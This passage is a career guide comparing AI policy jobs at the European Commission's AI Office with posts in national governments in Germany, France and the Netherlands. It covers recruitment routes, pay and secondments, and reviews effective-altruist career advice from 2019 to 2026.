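EPSO ranks AD5 candidates by their scores, whatever their nationality. The Commission considers nationality later, when it recruits from the resulting list. *Make a difference* (2026), the Commission's vacancy notice for an AI Office lawyer, names 14 underrepresented countries and encourages their citizens to apply. Germany and the Netherlands are among them, but France and Italy are not. The Commission reserves no posts for any country, and EU staff law lets it act against a serious imbalance between nationalities only if it still chooses on merit. A Dutch passport therefore won't make up for a weak application, but it may help when two candidates look equally good.

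The Blue Book scheme goes further and applies nationality quotas in the first round of selection. The table compares four countries using the guide's averages for the traineeship.

| Country | AD5 applicants in 2026 | Applicants per million inhabitants (approx.) | Blue Book success rate, 2019–22 | Underrepresented at the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 11,699 | 140 | 12.3% | Yes |
| France | 10,939 | 160 | 10.3% | No |
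| Netherlands | 2,729 | 150 | 10.0% | Yes |
| Italy | 79,343 | 1,350 | 5.9% | No |

Italians made up 45 per cent of all AD5 applicants. Euronews' *Why are Northern Europeans snubbing EPSO and the EU institutions?* (2026) links low interest in Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries to their stronger job markets. If few of their citizens reach the list, the Commission will have trouble correcting the imbalance, and the Germans and Dutch who do reach it should be in demand.

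### Getting a job in Berlin, Paris or The Hague

German federal ministries advertise posts one by one, as does the Bundesnetzagentur in Bonn. There is no general entrance examination, although the Foreign Office runs its own. A policy post in the senior grade normally requires a master's degree and excellent German. Citizens of other EU countries can apply for most posts, but some sensitive ones are only for Germans, and many ministry jobs involve a security check. A new graduate on the usual pay scale for public employees starts at roughly €4,900 a month before tax. That is more than the basic salary on the lowest graduate-level contract in Brussels, but the contract agent will usually have more to spend because of lower deductions and the expatriation allowance.

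France still relies on competitive examinations for permanent posts. The most prestigious leads to the Institut national du service public, which replaced the École nationale d'administration in 2022 and trains future senior officials. Regional institutes train the *attachés* who do much of the ministries' policy work, and the DGCCRF recruits inspectors through its own competition. These examinations all require French good enough to compete with people who went to French schools. Citizens of other EU countries can apply, except for posts tied to national sovereignty. An *attaché* starts on basic pay of around €2,000 a month before tax, plus bonuses that vary by ministry and can be substantial. Ministries and regulators also hire specialists on contracts without an examination, and these posts are the first place to look for an engineer or data protection lawyer who wants to work at the CNIL.

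The Dutch government hires mostly through open vacancies and has a two-year trainee programme for recent graduates. Citizens of other EU countries can apply for all but a few posts, mainly those involving state secrets or public order. However, policy officers usually need fluent Dutch. Graduates tend to start on €3,000 to €4,000 a month before tax, plus a personal budget worth about 16 per cent of salary.

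Ministries rarely publish how many people apply for each post, so nobody can directly compare the odds with those in Brussels. But the language requirement shrinks the field. A vacancy in The Hague attracts mainly Dutch speakers, while the AD5 competition is open to graduates from 27 countries.

### Moving between the levels

A seconded national expert works in an EU institution for a limited time while still employed and paid by their government at home. The Commission usually adds a daily allowance. Experts normally need three years of professional experience and a year with their current employer. A secondment initially lasts between six months and two years and can usually be extended to four years in total. The expert then returns to their employer at home with contacts in Brussels. National officials who want to learn how the Commission works can also spend three to five months there.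 Both routes depend on a manager at home agreeing to do without the official during that time.

A post at a Permanent Representation is another way to spend time in Brussels. Most staff come from a ministry at home and stay for a few years. Outsiders have their best chance before a Council presidency, because governments start recruiting extra staff about a year ahead, as *EAs interested in EU policy* points out. Applicants compete mainly with their compatriots. Greece, whose presidency starts in July 2027, should be hiring now. Italy follows in January 2028 and the Netherlands in July 2029.

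Moving from the Commission to a capital takes more planning. Permanent EU officials can take unpaid leave to work elsewhere for up to 12 years over a career, so they can try a ministry without giving up their status, though often for lower pay. Contract agents do not have this protection and must apply like anyone else. In Berlin or The Hague, they can apply for advertised jobs, and their knowledge of the AI Act should help them considerably. In Paris, years at the AI Office would strengthen an application for a specialist contract but do not replace the examination.

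There are few figures on how often people move between Brussels and national capitals, but the rules favour national officials going to Brussels, since secondment lets them try it without resigning. Advisers have generally thought it easier to move in that direction.

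## What have advisers recommended, and does it still hold?

Few people have published advice on whether to start in Brussels or in a national capital. Much of this advice comes from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to choose careers that let them do the most good. On its page *European AI policy careers*, BlueDot, a non-profit that runs courses on AI governance, admits that it has no expertise on the subject and refers readers to posts from 2019 and 2020.

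### The advice from 2019 to 2026

Lauro Langosco wrote the 2019 post after talking to people in the EU institutions, national governments and similar bodies, and had no experience in the field. Langosco leaned towards starting in a national government, for two main reasons. The EU's powers are strongest in trade and commercial regulation, so a career in Brussels is a bet that such rules will matter for AI. People also seemed to move from a national government to the EU more easily than back. Several interviewees added that careers in the Commission were slow, and that someone interested in technology could get stuck in fisheries for years, but Langosco was least sure of this. The comparison takes less than a page, and the rest of the post explains how to get into the EU institutions.

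*AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans* (2020), written anonymously, recommends different starting points for different subjects. People interested in foreign policy or military AI should start at home, because national governments make the decisions even in NATO and in the EU's common foreign policy. Those interested in commercial regulation should probably go straight to Brussels, although starting in Berlin or Paris might work equally well. The writer had spent about a year thinking about their own career, attended a workshop and talked to people in the field, and called much of the analysis "fairly superficial".

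By February 2024 negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, and the anonymous post *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb ’24)* named the new AI Office as the largest opportunity. Its author urged readers to join immediately, expecting early decisions to shape later ones. The author also expected national authorities to play an "enormous role" in enforcement, and told readers they could stay in their own capital because member states have so much influence through the Council. The author had a strong network and had given career advice to dozens of people, but wrote only two sentences about the national authorities.

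The advice to hurry to Brussels is now dated. The AI Office has more than doubled in size since 2024, so newcomers join teams with established methods. Many national authorities are now where the AI Office was in 2024, with new powers, few specialists and procedures still to write. One argument on artificialintelligenceact.eu for joining the AI Office was that early recruits to a growing organisation would have room to take on leadership roles. That argument may now be stronger for joining a regulator in Bonn or The Hague.

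Several current and former Commission employees made a new case for Brussels in *More EAs should consider working for the EU* (2026). They report that an official in some posts has almost sole control over whole chapters of a draft law or over tens of millions of euros a year. But they consider most Commission jobs "fairly low impact", and they think the choice of unit matters much more than seniority. In a footnote they add that the case for national careers is also very strong, and that the movement arguably neglects these careers even more, but they do not discuss this further.

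### Who is giving the advice

None of these authors mentions having worked at both levels. Langosco had worked at neither. The 2026 authors work for the Commission, which they know best, and published their post four days before applications opened for the AD5 competition, which they encouraged readers to enter. Still, people who only wanted to recruit would be unlikely to admit that most of the jobs have little influence, so their account of the differences between units deserves some trust.

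The guides are also less independent of one another than they look. The 2020 writer sent readers to Langosco's post for details about Brussels. The 2020 writer probably also wrote the anonymous *Report on careers in politics and policy in Germany*, because the report and the 2020 guide explain their author's anonymity in an identical sentence. But a former employee of a German federal ministry confirmed the report's account of the civil service in a comment, so it is one of the better-supported descriptions of national work.

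No study in this literature follows people who started in Brussels and compares their careers with those of people who started in a national capital. The closest thing to a record of careers is the Talos Network's count of its alumni's jobs, which does not separate EU posts from national ones. *Support Talos AI policy placements* (2025), the network's appeal to donors for €200,000 towards placements in European government institutions, calls these placements "arguably the most counterfactually valuable", meaning that the work would probably not happen without them. The same appeal says it is unclear whether government placements achieve more than those at think tanks.

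### Do national governments offer broader power?

Langosco's worry that Brussels offers influence over little beyond commercial rules was reasonable in 2019, when the EU had no AI law. But the AI Act made commercial regulation a way to supervise frontier models, and the Commission now has more control over AI developers than most national ministries do.

Brussels would lose some of this advantage if governments began to treat advanced AI mainly as a security matter. Chiara, who works at Talos, asks in *Europe's current role in the global governance of AI* whether the EU could turn its economic power into influence over security if member states started making frontier AI policy at home. *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?*, a list of arguments from early 2022, includes a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual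 work as well as people can. If AGI came out of a military or intelligence project, the EU would have little say, because it has no equivalent of the American defence and intelligence agencies.

A reader of the 2022 list also doubted that the EU could act quickly in a crisis. The list's author agreed that the American president could respond faster to an emergency lasting a few months, but hoped that by then a regulator with the power to inspect AI systems would already exist. The AI Office is fairly close to such a regulator, since the Commission can restrict a dangerous model without a new law. But the office depends on a small evaluation team and has no authority over military projects.

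A national ministry can offer a wide range of work on AI. Evelyn Grass, who heads the AI unit in Germany's digital ministry, describes some of it in Apolitical's *Building AI governance that keeps pace with technology* (2026). She is one of the leads on the AI Act in Germany and represents the country at the OECD. The ministry also supports work on frontier models, reviews copyright law and develops AI tools for public authorities. Few posts at the AI Office are likely to cover as much.

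However, Grass runs the unit, and a junior official would have a smaller share of this work. According to the German report, civil servants rarely move between ministries, except to the Chancellery. A national government's broad powers therefore help only those officials who are already in the ministry that uses them. A graduate who joins the digital ministry, for example, can't count on moving to the defence ministry if AI becomes mainly a military question.

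Langosco's interviewees found foreign and security policy hard to influence because established schools of thought dominated it. Langosco also expected foreign policy officials to contribute little to AI regulation. The Finnish-Norwegian appeal and the Paris Declaration of autumn 2026 are evidence against that prediction. Foreign ministries may be easier for an AI specialist to influence now than in 2019.

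### Is it easier to move to Brussels than back?

The secondment rules still support Langosco on this point. *AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans* adds that the EU's diplomatic service fills its top posts from national governments, but EU diplomats do not get top national posts.

The German figures are a stronger reason to start at home. About 75 per cent of senior ministry officials had entered public service within four years of graduating, according to a 2006 study cited in the German report. A German who spends six years on contracts at the AI Office would apply to a ministry later in their career than most of its senior officials did. The figures are 20 years old, and the digital ministry is new and may recruit differently. Grass came to digital policy from antitrust law, so late entry is possible, but someone who wants to run a department in Berlin takes a risk by starting elsewhere.

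This is also a reason not to copy American advice. *AI policy in the US government*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, generally recommends against starting in a low-level civil service job, because it takes so long to reach a senior one. It favours building expertise elsewhere and entering at a higher level. That can work in Washington, where officials often move between government, think tanks and contractors, and where each new president brings in political appointees. In Berlin, the same plan could keep a candidate out of government permanently.

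The best reply to Langosco is that some people can start in Brussels, so an easy move there later is worth little to them. Most of the work evaluating frontier models is at the AI Office, and an engineer who wants to do it can apply there directly. Secondment is also temporary, and a few years in a ministry won't help much with the AD5 tests. A national start makes most sense for people who are unsure what they want, or who might later want a senior post at home.

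The 2020 writer warned that contacts and expertise lose value when a person changes jurisdiction, but gave the example of a move from Berlin to Washington. The loss is probably smaller between Berlin and Brussels, because officials in both cities work on the same laws and often know each other.

### How much can a junior official decide?

People who know the Commission have said for years that junior officials can influence EU laws. Langosco heard in 2019 that only two or three relatively junior officials might draft a given law. The Blue Book guide, *EAs interested in EU policy*, is more cautious. It says that it is somewhat difficult for one person to make major changes, but reports that some junior officials have influenced important laws or large spending programmes.

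German ministries seem to work much the same way. Civil servants draft most bills, and ministers rarely have the time or staff to oppose them. A long-serving director-general in the economics ministry reportedly said, "No matter the conductor, we always play the Ninth." Junior officials' influence is therefore a good reason to work in government but a weak reason to prefer Brussels.

At both levels, officials lose much of this freedom when politicians take an interest. The Commission employees cite a 2023 animal welfare reform, which the Commission dropped after farmers protested in Brussels. A reader of Langosco's post made the same point about AI, which two commissioners had already made a priority. The reader argued that officials have less freedom the more a commissioner's political advisers care about a subject. The delay to the high-risk rules fits this pattern, because national leaders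 had been pressing for simplification.

Junior staff have the most freedom on technical questions that few politicians follow. *More EAs should consider working for the EU* mentions the question of which kinds of evaluation frontier AI companies have to run. An engineer at the AI Office may decide this with a handful of colleagues, and the decision can change what a company does before it releases a model. At a national authority, the equivalent might be deciding how inspectors test a hiring tool for bias.

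People going to the Commission need to choose their unit carefully, because the first one tends to determine where they go next. Outsiders often can't tell which units have influence, so the 2026 authors suggest talking to Commission staff before accepting an offer. Someone who passes the AD5 competition and takes the first available post could spend years on a subject unrelated to AI. A contract at the AI Office is less secure but avoids this problem. Another experienced official warned in the comments that idealistic people who join a department with a different culture can face friction, sometimes amounting to harassment.

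### Which level is more short of people?

The advisers usually judge how neglected a career path is by counting the members of their own movement in it. In early 2022, about five members worked full-time on EU AI governance. The Commission employees guessed in 2026 that roughly two dozen worked in the EU institutions on all subjects, from animal welfare to global health. They thought national careers might be even more neglected, but gave no figures.

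Such counts are a poor guide to where one more person would be useful, because a regulator can have no effective altruists and plenty of good AI specialists, or the reverse. One reader objected that the Commission's health and environment departments had employed many idealistic people for decades. The authors replied that few of those people choose their subject by how much good they could do. That may be true, but it is weak evidence of whether AI policy is short of competent staff.

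Staff numbers are a better measure, and by that measure national governments seem to need people badly. Euronews' *EU capitals are falling behind Brussels in staff and tech* (2026) argues that member states, especially the smaller ones, should strengthen their representation in Brussels. Government delegates attend about 140 committees and working parties there. In 2019 a think tank counted between 69 and 200 people at each Permanent Representation, so the smallest had about one person for every two groups, though officials also travel from the capitals. Many national AI authorities have only just started hiring.

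But a new recruit can't always achieve much just because an authority is short of staff. A good engineer may have little to do at an authority without a budget or legal powers. The AI Office already has urgent work and struggles to hire people for it, for the reasons Transformer found, so a qualified engineer willing to live in Brussels is hard to replace. Lawyers and generalists are easier to find there, and some may make more difference in a national capital where nobody else understands the AI Act.

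### Does the size of the home country matter?

Langosco thought that for someone from a small country, the EU might be the most powerful institution within reach. *AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans* ranks Germany, France and Britain first for influence on foreign policy, followed at some distance by countries such as Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Sweden. It would rarely advise a Dane to enter German foreign policy, so in practice most people can choose only between Brussels and their own capital.

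Votes in the Council support this view, but they are not the only source of influence. The 2022 list draws on first-hand experience of digital negotiations, in which Estonia counted for much more than the size of its economy would suggest. In that experience, expertise makes far more difference when only one or two delegations have it than when they all do. A small ministry may also give one official the whole AI file, which several people would share in Berlin.

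The Council presidency is a weaker argument for working in a small country's capital than it seems after Cyprus's success with the omnibus, because each country holds it only once every thirteen and a half years. A Cypriot who joins the ministry now would wait until 2039 for the next one. Someone from Lithuania or Greece could be in a ministry for the 2027 presidencies, but would need another reason to stay afterwards.

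A country can also matter for reasons other than its size. The 2020 writer saw little point in working on science and technology policy in any European country except Britain, because the others seemed unlikely to produce leading AI companies. Mistral AI started in Paris three years later, and France soon had its own developer to defend in the negotiations on the AI Act. The Netherlands matters because its officials have a say over ASML's exports.

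### Did the 2020 forecast hold?

The 2020 guide predicted that the EU would soon pass a law on AI, that later decisions would probably matter less, and that the next major law would take another 10 to 20 years. The author's only precedent was the EU's data protection regulation, which came about 20 years after the previous major directive. This prediction was one reason the author rated careers in American national security policy above careers in EU regulation.

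The AI omnibus took effect two years after the publication of the AI Act. Experts disagree about how much it changed. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the AI Act too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and thinks the EU has mainly bought itself time. Philip Haynes, an emeritus professor of public policy, writes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* (2026) that the omnibus is the first major revision to the Act's implementation. When the Parliament approved the omnibus, it stressed in a press release that the Act's main provisions would remain.

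The omnibus is not a second AI Act, so the forecast could still be right that no comparable law will arrive before 2034. But the opportunity to shape AI policy did not close as soon as predicted. The AI Act took four more years to finish, and the rules for general-purpose models were added during that time. A policy officer who arrived in Brussels in 2024, supposedly too late, could still have worked on the omnibus.
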